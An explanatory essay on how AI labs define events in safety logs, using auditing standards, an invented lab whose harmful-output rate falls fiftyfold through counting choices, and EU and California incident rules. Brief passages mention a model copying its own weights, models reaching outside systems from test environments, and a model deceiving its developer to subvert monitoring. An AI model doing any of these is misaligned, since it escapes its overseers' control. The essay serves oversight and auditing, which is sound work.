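# Who decides what counts as an event when AI labs are audited

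## What does it mean for a record to be complete?

An audit is an outsider's check of a statement that an organisation makes about itself. Auditors of AI developers have to work largely from logs, the records that software writes automatically as it runs, because nobody can watch a model handle every request. Developers also make statements about the logs. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists six claims that companies commonly make about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending email. Two of the six are "Every external action is logged" and "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof".

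Suppose a developer with a public chat assistant announces that it logs every safety event, and hires an auditor to confirm this. She opens the log for March and finds 212 entries, each with a time, a conversation number and a short description. She can't tell from these whether there should be 212 entries or 2,000. To find out, she has to know what the company means by a safety event. It might mean a reply that its filter blocked, or any request for dangerous help, whether or not the filter flagged it. She also has to know whether nine requests for the same forbidden thing in one conversation count as nine events or one, and whether the staff's own use of the model counts or only the public product. If the company made these choices before she arrived, she may well find that the log is complete and still not know much about how safe the assistant was in March.

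### Units, events and boundaries

Accountants met the nine-or-one problem long before AI developers did. They use the term *unit of account* for whatever a record counts as one item. In an AI log, it might be a message, a session or a test run. This sense of the phrase is fairly new; it earlier meant a currency or some other measuring unit. Rutherford (2022), in *Individuating Assets and Liabilities in Financial Accounting*, finds what is possibly the earliest use in a 2005 discussion paper. Staff of the Canadian Accounting Standards Board wrote that paper for the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes international accounting standards. The IASB formally defined the term in its 2018 conceptual framework, which sets out the general ideas behind its standards and is published by its parent organisation, the IFRS Foundation. The framework defines the unit of account as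 the right or obligation, or the group of them, to which an accountant applies the rules on recognition (whether an item goes into the accounts) and measurement (at what amount).

The choice of unit can greatly change the figures a company reports. An oil company may drill several wells in a field and find that some are dry. If its accountants treat the whole field as one asset, the cost of the dry wells stays on the balance sheet as part of the cost of finding the oil. If they treat each well as an asset, they record the cost of the dry ones as a loss. Rutherford observes that the same underlying events can produce two very different numbers.

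How we divide the past into events also depends on our interests. Rutherford uses the philosopher David Boersema's example of the Battle of Waterloo, which may have begun when Napoleon committed his troops, when someone fired the first shot, or when the armies engaged. Historians choose among these starting points according to what they want to know. Rutherford also describes a row of dwellings opposite his study window. Most people would count ten buildings if they are Victorian cottages, but only one if they are a recent student block built to look like cottages. Financial interests can matter too. If small buildings attracted disproportionately low tax, he adds, the block's developer would probably count differently.

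In financial accounting, companies mostly don't choose the unit of account. According to the IASB staff paper *Unit of account* (2016), the Board regards the unit as something to decide when it writes each standard. About half of the respondents who commented on the Board's proposals explicitly agreed, though a few pointed out that the companies preparing accounts would also apply the concept. In the March example, the developer chose the unit itself and then used it to prepare its own record.

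Under a logging rule, an *event* is an occurrence that someone must record, as defined by the rule's author. An occurrence outside that definition is not an event, however alarming it is. The *reporting boundary* separates the activity that an organisation must count from the activity that it need not. *Criteria* are the standards against which an auditor judges a claim. *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) explicitly connects the last two terms. It covers the checking of companies' environmental and social reports and comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for auditors. Under ISSA 5000, the reporting boundary takes in the activities, operations, relationships or resources that belong in the report, and the criteria determine that boundary, so whoever writes the criteria decides what the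 organisation must count.

### Occurrence and completeness

Even if the auditor has the company's definition of a safety event, the log could still contain invented entries or omit events that belong in it. Auditors of financial statements distinguish these two errors under ISA 315, the IAASB standard on identifying where accounts may contain errors. As ACCA, a professional body for accountants, words it, *occurrence* means that the recorded transactions and events took place and pertain to the organisation, while *completeness* means that "all transactions and events that should have been recorded have been recorded". *Integrity* is a separate property, which means that nobody has altered or deleted entries since the software wrote them. A log can have full integrity and still lack an event that the software never recorded.

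The two errors call for tests that run in opposite directions. To test occurrence, an auditor picks an entry in the ledger and looks for outside evidence of it, such as a delivery note. To test completeness, she starts with the delivery notes and looks for each one in the ledger. A sample drawn from the ledger can't reveal a missing sale, however large the sample, because it contains only sales that were recorded. In its reviews of audit work, ACCA has raised as a common deficiency that auditors test sales from ledger reports when they should have started from sales orders or till rolls.

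An AI log often has no equivalent of the till roll. As Zhao points out, an agent writes its own log, and by default nothing else records each of its actions. The auditor needs a *second writer*, a party or component outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same activity. A *gateway*, a component through which every relevant action must pass, can serve as one. In a teaching case Zhao constructed, a firm's agent logged three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The auditor finds the fourth by *reconciliation*, matching the two records to see what one of them lacks. She still doesn't know what happened, because the agent may have sent the email by a path that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao calls the email "undecidable" until another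 record shows who sent it.

In the same case, tracing from outside cannot make up for a claim that leaves events out. The firm originally claimed that a person approves every external email. To make such a claim checkable, Zhao asks the claimant to fix four things before anyone reads a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The firm then makes a narrower claim, that the agent complied with version 3 of a named policy whenever it emailed an attachment to an outsider in March. This claim no longer covers emails without attachments, and one approval can now cover a batch. If an auditor finds an unapproved email with no attachment in the gateway's record, that email doesn't count against the new claim.

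Completeness under ISA 315 therefore depends on which events "should" have been recorded. The auditor can learn from a second writer's record that something happened and that the log omits it, but she can judge only by the criteria whether it should have been there.

### Who wrote the criteria

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the general standard for checking statements other than past financial accounts, requires an auditor to determine that the criteria themselves are suitable before accepting the work. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are complete when information prepared under them does not omit relevant factors that could reasonably be expected to affect the decisions of the people relying on it. A log can therefore be complete in the ISA 315 sense even if the criteria behind it are incomplete. The auditor with the 212 entries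 has such a log if the company's definition leaves out things that the assistant's users would want to know about.

IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) illustrates how much complete criteria have to settle with the example of a manufacturer that reports the proportion of "green" energy it uses. Its criteria may be complete if they state, among other things, which facilities and products the figure covers, what "green energy" and "total energy" mean, how to measure each, and in what unit. The next year the manufacturer extends the claim to its major suppliers, and the old criteria no longer suffice because they do not define "major supplier" or specify which of the suppliers' facilities to include. An AI developer would be in much the same position if it wrote its event definition for a chat product and then began to sell agents that act inside customers' computer systems.

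If the criteria are unsuitable and the client will not change them, an auditor working under ISAE 3000 must decline the engagement, unless the law requires her to take it. If she discovers the problem after accepting, she must consider withdrawing. If she continues, she must express a qualified or adverse conclusion, or disclaim any conclusion.

How closely the auditor has to examine the criteria depends on where they came from. Criteria set by law, or by a recognised body of experts that follows a transparent process, are presumed suitable unless something indicates otherwise. Criteria designed for a particular engagement get no such presumption, and they are unsuitable if they lead to information that misleads its readers. IAASB also expects the auditor to consider who selected the criteria and how much room for bias there is in applying them. It thinks it desirable for the people who will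 rely on the report to acknowledge that specially designed criteria suit their purposes. In its later guide, IAASB warns that a company writing its own criteria may "intentionally or unintentionally" produce incomplete ones, for example by choosing only those that make it look good. If a company alters recognised criteria so that they differ from what its sector commonly uses, that may be a sign of management bias.

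The test doesn't require proof of motive, which is an advantage because auditors can rarely establish motive. One weakness is that it relies on professional judgement about what readers need. Another is that in many engagements, as IAASB acknowledges, the organisation responsible for the subject also measures it and engages the auditor, so whoever wrote the criteria may be paying the person who judges them. Also, only auditors who work under such a standard have a duty to ask the question. Zhao adapts the method's structure to AI agents but does not claim that the resulting verdicts are assurance opinions.

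### Falsifying, performing and choosing

The developer of the chat assistant could arrive at a reassuring March log by three quite different routes.

The company could falsify the log by deleting an entry, inventing one, or leaving out one that its own definition required. It could also change how the assistant behaves during the period it expects the auditor to examine. If its staff knew that the auditor would look at the second week of March, they could run the assistant with unusually strict settings for those seven days. The log of that week would be true and complete, but a poor guide to the other weeks. The IAASB cautions auditors about this sort of risk, since discussing the nature and timing of detailed procedures with the client may make them too predictable. The remaining option is to choose what the log counts. Suppose the company defines a safety event as a conversation in which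 the filter blocked a reply, and faithfully records every one. A conversation in which the filter missed a dangerous reply then produces no entry, even though nobody has altered a record or changed how the assistant behaves.

An auditor needs to know whether entries were suppressed, good behaviour was staged, or the definition of an event left something out, because the usual tools don't work equally well in all three cases. The IAASB defines a *misstatement* as a difference between what the organisation reports and what a proper application of the criteria would give, including omissions. A suppressed entry is a misstatement, and tracing from an outside source can expose it. Unannounced checks give some protection against staged good behaviour. But a missed dangerous reply that falls outside the definition is not a misstatement, and the auditor can object to its absence only by objecting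 to the criteria. The question of who defines an event is about this choice of what to count, which, unlike falsification, need not involve deceit. The IAASB defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage, whereas an engineer can choose a poor unit of account with no advantage in mind.

### Reasons to count less

A record must have some boundary, and there are legitimate reasons for a narrow one, most obviously cost. Under the IFRS Foundation's framework, costs generally rise as the unit of account gets smaller, and accountants should split rights or obligations from a single source only where the more useful information is worth the expense. For an AI developer, a record of every message costs more to store and review than a record of every session.

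Privacy is also a reason to record less. Conversation logs contain what people typed, some of it about their health or their marriages, and a second writer's copy doubles the exposure. Zhao therefore suggests that the second record keep only the fields needed for the verdict, with limits on access and retention. Confidentiality can also be a sound reason for leaving things out of a published report, but IAASB cautions that criteria allowing this may not be relevant or complete enough. It makes exceptions for cases such as a law that forbids disclosure because it might prejudice an investigation.

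Some items meet a definition but aren't worth reporting to readers, and the IFRS Foundation's framework allows accountants to leave out items whose recognition would give users nothing useful. Including too much can also make a report harder to understand. The IAASB accepts that an organisation may have to balance a comprehensive report against one concise enough to understand, and its definition of a misstatement in sustainability reports covers information that obscures the rest. If the chat developer logged every time its filter ran, the entries that mattered in March might be hard to find among several million irrelevant ones.

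From the outside, a boundary drawn for these reasons can look the same as one drawn to keep a number small. An engineer who logs sessions because logging messages is too expensive and a manager who prefers sessions because there are fewer of them will configure the log the same way. The auditor can ask for the reasoning. Where a company departs from the criteria common in its sector, the IAASB tells auditors to consider whether the change has a reasonable basis and has been sufficiently disclosed and explained. Under ISAE 3000, the criteria must in any case be available to the people who rely on the report, so a developer that will show its count of safety events but not its definition of one has not yet given the auditor something she can properly accept.

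## How can a complete log leave out what matters?

A definition of a safety event has no effect until engineers build it into software. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a proposed design for supervising agents while they run, notes that whether an ordinary log entry appears depends on the code that would produce it. To turn raw activity into a log, somebody has to choose where in the system to start recording, how to group the activity into units, how to label each unit and whose activity to include.

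Every developer has to make these choices, and each one allows a move, deliberate or not, that changes the reported figures without a false entry. *Pre-filtering* removes or changes activity before counting starts. *Splitting* divides one occurrence into several units, and *bundling* merges several into one. *Reclassification* puts an occurrence in a category that the rule doesn't cover, and *relocation* shifts an activity to a place, period or organisation outside the reporting boundary.

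In all four cases, the developer can truthfully claim that "every event is recorded", because the claim covers only what fits the developer's own definition of an event. If nothing fit that definition, even an empty log would be complete.

### An invented lab

Suppose a lab has promised to log every harmful output and publish the daily rate. Its model handles 1,000,000 requests a day, and 500 of them, or 5 per 10,000, produce a harmful output. The lab then makes a series of choices about its log, while the model and the way people use it stay the same.

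| Choice | Harmful outputs in the log | Units in the log | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record everything the model produces | 500 | 1,000,000 | 5 |
| Start recording after the filter | 200 | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| Leave out "test traffic" | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Count sub-requests | 100 | 10,000,000 | 0.1 |
| Send 40% of traffic to a partner | 60 | 6,000,000 | 0.1 |

Suppose a lab's model produces 500 harmful outputs in a month, and a filter rewrites 300 of them before anybody sees them. If recording starts after the filter, the log contains only the other 200. This is an accurate record of what reached users, and the filter has protected people, but the log doesn't show how often the model produces harmful outputs. If next month's model produced 1,000 and a better filter rewrote 800, the log would again show 200. The difference matters to customers who run the model without the filter,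 and to the lab if the filter breaks. Researchers running clinical trials can create a similar gap by removing some patients before randomly assigning the rest to treatments.

OpenAI takes a protective step like this in a real product. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company re-routes sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones. This presumably helps the people concerned, but anyone who judged the original models by their everyday traffic would miss many of the conversations most likely to go wrong.

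Next, the invented lab exempts test traffic from the count. Some exemption is reasonable, because staff and hired testers provoke harmful outputs on purpose, and a lab that tested more would otherwise look worse. But this lab defines test traffic as any request that seems to probe the model's safeguards, whoever sends it. Half of the remaining 200 harmful outputs fit that definition, and some of them went to members of the public who wanted the harmful answer. Few harmless requests fit it, so the total stays at about 1,000,000 and the rate halves. The log now leaves out the people who try hardest to get something dangerous, although every label is correct under the lab's own rules. Arguments over whether a developer has "released" a model or only "previewed" it also depend on how the terms are defined.

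Even an honest developer may not know which label is right. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, the steps in which a model uses a tool to run code, send a message or do something else outside the conversation. Some looked like attempts to steal data. Anthropic believes many of these were evaluations, but it has a limited view of its customers' systems and often can't tell a simulated action from a real one.

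The lab then changes its unit. Each request sets off about ten internal steps, such as a search, a draft and a check, and the lab starts to count these sub-requests. The 100 harmful outputs are now 100 harmful sub-requests in 10,000,000. The whole fall comes from multiplying the original rate by the share of harmful outputs that gets past the filter and the share that escapes the test label, then dividing by the number of units per request:

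5 × 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.1 per 10,000

The rate has fallen fiftyfold without a false entry, and an outsider who saw only the published rate couldn't tell this lab from one whose model had become fifty times safer. The last tenfold drop occurs only if the log marks just one of the ten sub-requests in each harmful request. If it marked all ten, the rate would stay at 1 per 10,000. Splitting requests hides how likely a whole request is to end badly, which is what a user would want to know. It can also hide harm that is visible only when several units are read together. OpenAI has noted that signs of risk may be spread across several messages or appear within otherwise ordinary conversations.

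Finally, the lab sends 40% of its traffic to a partner company that runs the model and keeps its own logs. If those requests are as risky as the rest, the lab's count of harmful outputs falls from 100 to 60 a day, but its rate doesn't change. Someone who follows only the count sees an improvement that hasn't happened. If the partner also doesn't use the lab's filter, its users receive 200 harmful outputs a day (40% of the original 500), none of which appear in the lab's log. If the lab instead sent away its riskiest traffic, which produced 80 of the 100 harmful outputs, its rate would fall too, to 20 in 6,000,000, or about 0.03 per 10,000.

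Published statistics often have boundaries like this, usually with no sign of evasion. For example, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers individual plans such as Free and Plus, so it doesn't describe use through plans that employers buy.

### Bundling

Bundling, unlike splitting, lowers the event count. If the original 500 harmful outputs occurred in 50 sessions, ten in each, a lab that counts harmful sessions has only 50 events to report. A rule requiring the lab to notify a regulator of more than 100 events a day would apply if it counted outputs, but not if it counted sessions. (Splitting can similarly bring a large occurrence under a size threshold, and some financial laws forbid this.) The session count also hides repetition, because a session with one harmful output counts the same as a session with forty.

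How bundling requests into sessions affects the rate depends on how long the sessions are. If the million requests form 100,000 sessions of ten requests each, 50 harmful sessions are still 5 per 10,000. If they form 20,000 sessions of fifty, the rate rises to 25 per 10,000. Bundling therefore lowers the count but may raise the rate. Splitting requests into sub-requests lowers the rate and can leave the count unchanged. A lab free to use both methods could lower both figures by publishing its count in sessions and its rate in sub-requests.

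Large-scale bundling has happened for sensible reasons. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US system through which online platforms report suspected child sexual exploitation. According to NCMEC (2025), reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because a new feature let large platforms combine related reports, such as those about one viral image. The combined reports still contain every user and incident, and NCMEC also published the 2024 incident count, 29.2 million. NCMEC attributed the rest of the fall to lower reporting by some platforms and the spread of end-to-end encryption, which limits what platforms can detect. A reader with only the two report totals couldn't have told how much of the fall came from counting reports differently and how much from losing information.

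The tipline also shows that a label can mislead even when nobody is trying to make a number smaller. Its reporting form has a single checkbox for "Generative AI". In the first half of 2025 NCMEC received 485,000 reports in that category, and *The New York Times* described them as a flood of AI-generated abuse material. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that these came from scanning training data for Amazon's AI models for matches to already known material. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The checkbox could mean several things, and readers assumed the most alarming one. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* separates the categories. Of the year's 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI, more than 1.1 million came from Amazon's scanning, and more than 182,000 involved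 offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-generated abuse material.

### One behaviour, two percentages

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often sensitive conversations occur on ChatGPT. It gave each estimate as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
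| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |

For psychosis or mania, the figure per user is about seven times the figure per message. The suicide estimates are harder to compare because they differ in definition as well as unit. The user figure covers explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts more generally. Applying the narrower definition to messages could only lower the message figure or leave it unchanged, so the gap due to the unit alone is at least as wide as the gap in the table.

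The user percentage is higher than the message percentage because one flagged message in a week is enough to count a person, while that person's unflagged messages lower the share of messages flagged. Gizmodo applied OpenAI's percentages to the company's weekly totals, including some 18 billion messages, and estimated that about 1.2 million people and nine million messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts or plans. Those figures imply roughly 800 million users sending about 22 messages each. By the same method, about 560,000 people sent 1.8 million messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania, or around three each. Counting messages therefore gives a smaller percentage but a larger total than counting people, so a company could use accurate numbers either to reassure or to alarm the public.

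OpenAI published figures in both units, which let readers see the difference, and nothing suggests that it chose the units to create a particular impression. It also warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers, and that later figures may not be comparable.

Anthropic reports most of its newer figures in only one unit. In its February 2026 study of agents, it estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It couldn't estimate the share of whole tasks that included an irreversible step, because it can't reliably link separate requests from its customers' software into sessions. The two shares could differ greatly. If every task took 125 tool calls and only the last was irreversible, the share would be 0.8% of calls but 100% of tasks. Anthropic also says its sample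 over-represents work that needs many calls.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, for signs that the assistant could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic reports a severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Because these rates count conversations, they don't show how many users were affected. If each user had ten conversations that week, the first rate could mean anything from 1 user in 1,300, with all ten conversations affected, to 1 in 130, with one affected conversation each. Anthropic also acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and so may miss patterns that develop over time, and it suggests studying users as well.

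A rate can also fall while the count rises, even if the unit stays the same, because more people use the product. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses OpenAI's figures to make a rough estimate of harm from one type of sensitive conversation across chatbots. Harm per exposure fell to about 55% of its earlier level while exposure roughly tripled, so total harm grew by around two thirds. The estimate depends on ChatGPT's users being typical of all chatbot users, which they may not be. In those circumstances, a developer that published only the rate would have reported an improvement.

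### Signs an auditor could look for

An auditor who finds fewer entries than she expected has to consider ordinary data loss as well as the four moves. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured this loss when several processes wrote to one log at the same time. The log silently lost about 10% of records with two writers and 31% with eight. Such a gap disproves the claim that the log is complete, but it isn't evidence that anyone left records out on purpose.

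She can sometimes estimate how many records are missing with a method ecologists use to count fish. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one log holds 80 actions, an independent log holds 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log contains 60% of the actions in the first, so if it contains 60% of all actions, the total is 100. Together the logs contain 92, so neither recorded the other eight. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tested a version of this method on software that loses records by itself. With a record of the end state (what the agent's actions had left behind), the estimated range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. With the two ordinary logs alone, it did in only 10. The method won't reveal pre-filtering if every log starts after the filter, because they all lack the same 300 outputs.

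To find pre-filtering, the auditor can ask for the filter's tally of rewrites, or send requests that she knows will make the model produce something harmful. In the invented lab, about 20 of every 50 harmful responses would get past the filter. None would appear in the final count, because the lab's definition treats anyone who probes the safeguards as a tester. Their absence would lead her to discover the tester label too. She can also test the model without the filter. OpenAI tests its models before deployment on conversations chosen to be difficult, though it cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

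*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which includes a checklist for complying with the EU's AI Act, suggests asking what level of detail the developer chose for its logs and whether there are events that the system doesn't capture automatically. An auditor can judge the answer about detail more easily by comparing the log with totals that don't depend on the lab's unit, such as invoices or user numbers. If the number of logged units rises tenfold overnight while those totals stay flat, the lab has probably split its unit, and the auditor can ask for the previous month's figures recounted in the new unit. To check whether the lab has bundled many outputs into one entry, she can ask how many outputs the largest entry contains. The lab can answer, and recount if needed, only if it keeps the individual outputs inside each session, as NCMEC's combined reports keep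 each incident.

Reclassification may leave one category with a disproportionate share of the harmful outputs. At the invented lab, the test label covers half of the harmful outputs that pass the filter but very few requests. Genuine testing would produce the same pattern, so the auditor has to check whether the requests came from staff accounts that the lab registered for testing in advance, which would support the label, or from paying customers. She should also find out whether the lab assigns the label before or after it learns that an output was harmful. A sudden change in a category's size is another reason to ask questions. Pfefferkorn calculates that reports from Amazon's AI services rose from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025, and wonders whether NCMEC ever called Amazon to ask why.

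Relocated activity leaves no trace in the log, so the auditor needs a separate list of every place where the model runs. She might assemble it from contracts, invoices and the developer's server inventory. The recruitment checklist also includes a helpful question about whether the logs record calls to outside AI components. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), which deals with AI built into personal devices, proposes checking incoming records against a list of the devices that should be reporting, and declaring missing observations instead of counting them as safe. If the invented lab followed that practice, its daily report would include a line marking the 4,000,000 sub-requests sent to its partner as unobserved.

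## What do current AI rules leave developers to define?

The invented lab could make its rate fall fiftyfold because it wrote every definition behind its own log. Real developers formally have less freedom. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident", California law defines a "critical safety incident", and six large AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. But the legal definitions are mostly based on severe harm. An auditor would want to examine everyday activity before anyone is harmed, and for that activity the rules generally state what a log is for and let the company decide what goes into it.

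### Logs under the EU AI Act

The main logging rule, *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, applies to "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and biometric identification, and systems that serve as safety components of products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A public chat assistant like the one in the March example would not normally qualify, but a recruitment tool built on the same model would.

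The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, but it doesn't define an event. The logs must capture events "relevant for" identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or change substantially, helping its provider (the company that sells it or puts it to use under its own name) monitor it once it is on the market, and helping customers monitor it in use. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, confirms that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

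The provider also influences how detailed the log must be. Article 12 calls for a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. The Act defines that purpose as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents (definition reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*).

A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants could log one event per vacancy, per applicant or per score. The three purposes limit this choice somewhat, because a log with one line per vacancy would hardly help anyone notice that the tool marks down people with career gaps. But they don't settle whether the log must include each score, or the part of the CV that produced it. If the tool relies on another company's general-purpose model, the tool's provider may not even be able to find out which part that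 was. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* points out that the tool's provider is responsible for complying with the high-risk rules, although it may lack technical information that only the model's developer has.

Lawmakers were much more exact about systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features. For these, Article 12 sets the unit to be logged as "each use" and requires at least the start and end time, the reference database, the input data where the search "has led to a match", and the identity of the people who verified the result. Because the input is required only for matches, if the system fails to recognise a wanted person, the minimum log will show that somebody was using the system but not whose face it missed. Privacy may be a good reason for this limit, since the alternative is to store the faces of everyone who walks past. But the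 gap resembles the one in the March example, where the filter's misses produced no entry.

A provider has some say in whether its product is high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that AI has a safety function where its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI whose failure would endanger people or property counts as a safety component too, whatever its purpose. A provider can also conclude that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk of harm and therefore isn't high-risk. The provider must document that assessment before the system goes on the market, and authorities can ask to see it. The provider must also register the system in an EU database.

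Article 12's duty to log events doesn't bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The EU delayed the rules partly because technical standards were late. Those standards are the most likely source of a definition, and could turn "events relevant for" into something closer to a list.

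Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page describes a similar duty for deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. Both duties cover only logs "under their control". This limit is reasonable, but it means that each company's duty depends on contracts and server arrangements, which determine who holds what. An employer may hold the whole log if a recruitment tool runs on its own servers, but only the final rankings if the tool runs on the provider's. If the developer of the underlying model records what the model did with each CV, that record may be outside the control of both the employer and the tool's provider.

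### Serious incidents

The Act's definition of a serious incident is more specific. It covers an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

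Developers didn't write this definition, and they would find it harder to relabel a death than a category of traffic, but they still have to apply it. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, observes that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague and that industry has broadly criticised the resulting confusion. A developer would have to judge, for example, whether its assistant's replies "indirectly" led a user to stop taking a medicine, and whether the illness that followed was "serious harm". Probably none of the 212 entries in the March log would count as a serious incident, and a dangerous reply that the filter missed would count only if it led to harm.

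Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents under Article 73. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes one aim of this duty as giving authorities early warning of harmful patterns. A reporting trigger that requires harm only partly serves this aim, because authorities receive the first warning after harm has already occurred.

For the largest AI labs, the more important duty is in Article 55. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could have widespread effects. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, providers of these models must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days, but it allows providers to rely on a code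 of practice to show that they comply.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) supplies much of the missing detail for companies that sign it. They must normally send a first report within two days if their model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. A breach includes theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and on which the model runs) and the model copying its own weights out of secure storage. Both count even if nobody is injured, so here the code covers more than the four outcomes in the Act.

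The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which seems to favour a company that doesn't look very hard. The code partly addresses this by committing signatories to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report incidents. These sources can reveal events missing from the company's own records.

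The code defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A developer has to report near misses only as part of a pattern that it can reasonably connect to a serious incident that did happen, and even then it can leave them out of the first report. A developer with a hundred near misses and no serious incident would therefore not have to file any reports under this commitment.

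The code also lets a company add similar incidents to its report of the first one if they occur within the reporting period, but it doesn't define "similar". If the same bad medical advice seriously harmed forty people in a fortnight, the authorities might receive one report. That report should still include every case, as NCMEC's combined reports did, but the number of reports would understate the number of incidents.

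In November 2025 the Commission added a reporting template, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. The template makes incidents easier to compare once a company has decided to report them. The code of practice carries less weight than a formal standard. The European Union notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and that following one does not create a presumption of compliance.

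### Research, testing and release

Much of what happens inside an AI lab may fall outside the Act. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market.

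Under *Recital 25* of the EU AI Act, which explains the Act's exemptions, the exemption for work before release covers "product-oriented" research as well as scientific research, so a company testing its next commercial product can use this exemption. The separate scientific exemption covers systems developed solely for research, so a lab's ordinary public assistant remains subject to the Act even when the lab's scientists use it to analyse their data.

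The harder cases concern models that a lab uses but hasn't released. Suppose a lab's engineers write code every day with a model more capable than any the lab sells. If this is testing before release, the Act doesn't cover it. But in the definitions that Eduverse reproduces, "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The engineers' coding tool might qualify, since they are using it for what it is meant to do.

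The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an early set of answers, supports the wider reading. It explains that a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system on the market or into service. Models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others are exempt, but only if they don't affect people's rights and have no systemic risk. A lab's most capable model would fail the last condition. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks from "the development" of such models, and the code's signatories commit to tracking serious incidents across a model's entire lifecycle.

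This reading is hard to apply for two reasons. The definition refers to own use "in the Union", so a lab whose staff used the model only in San Francisco could argue that it hadn't put the model into service in the EU. Outsiders also usually have to rely on the lab's own description to know whether its engineers were testing the model or using it. The boundary between testing and use now matters in practice, because in 2026 several models reached other organisations' systems from test environments.

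### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an archived copy of the law as enacted). They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The duty isn't limited to released models, and the state's reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use.

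The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it "results in death or bodily injury". The second is a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The fourth, and the only one that doesn't require harm to have occurred, is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

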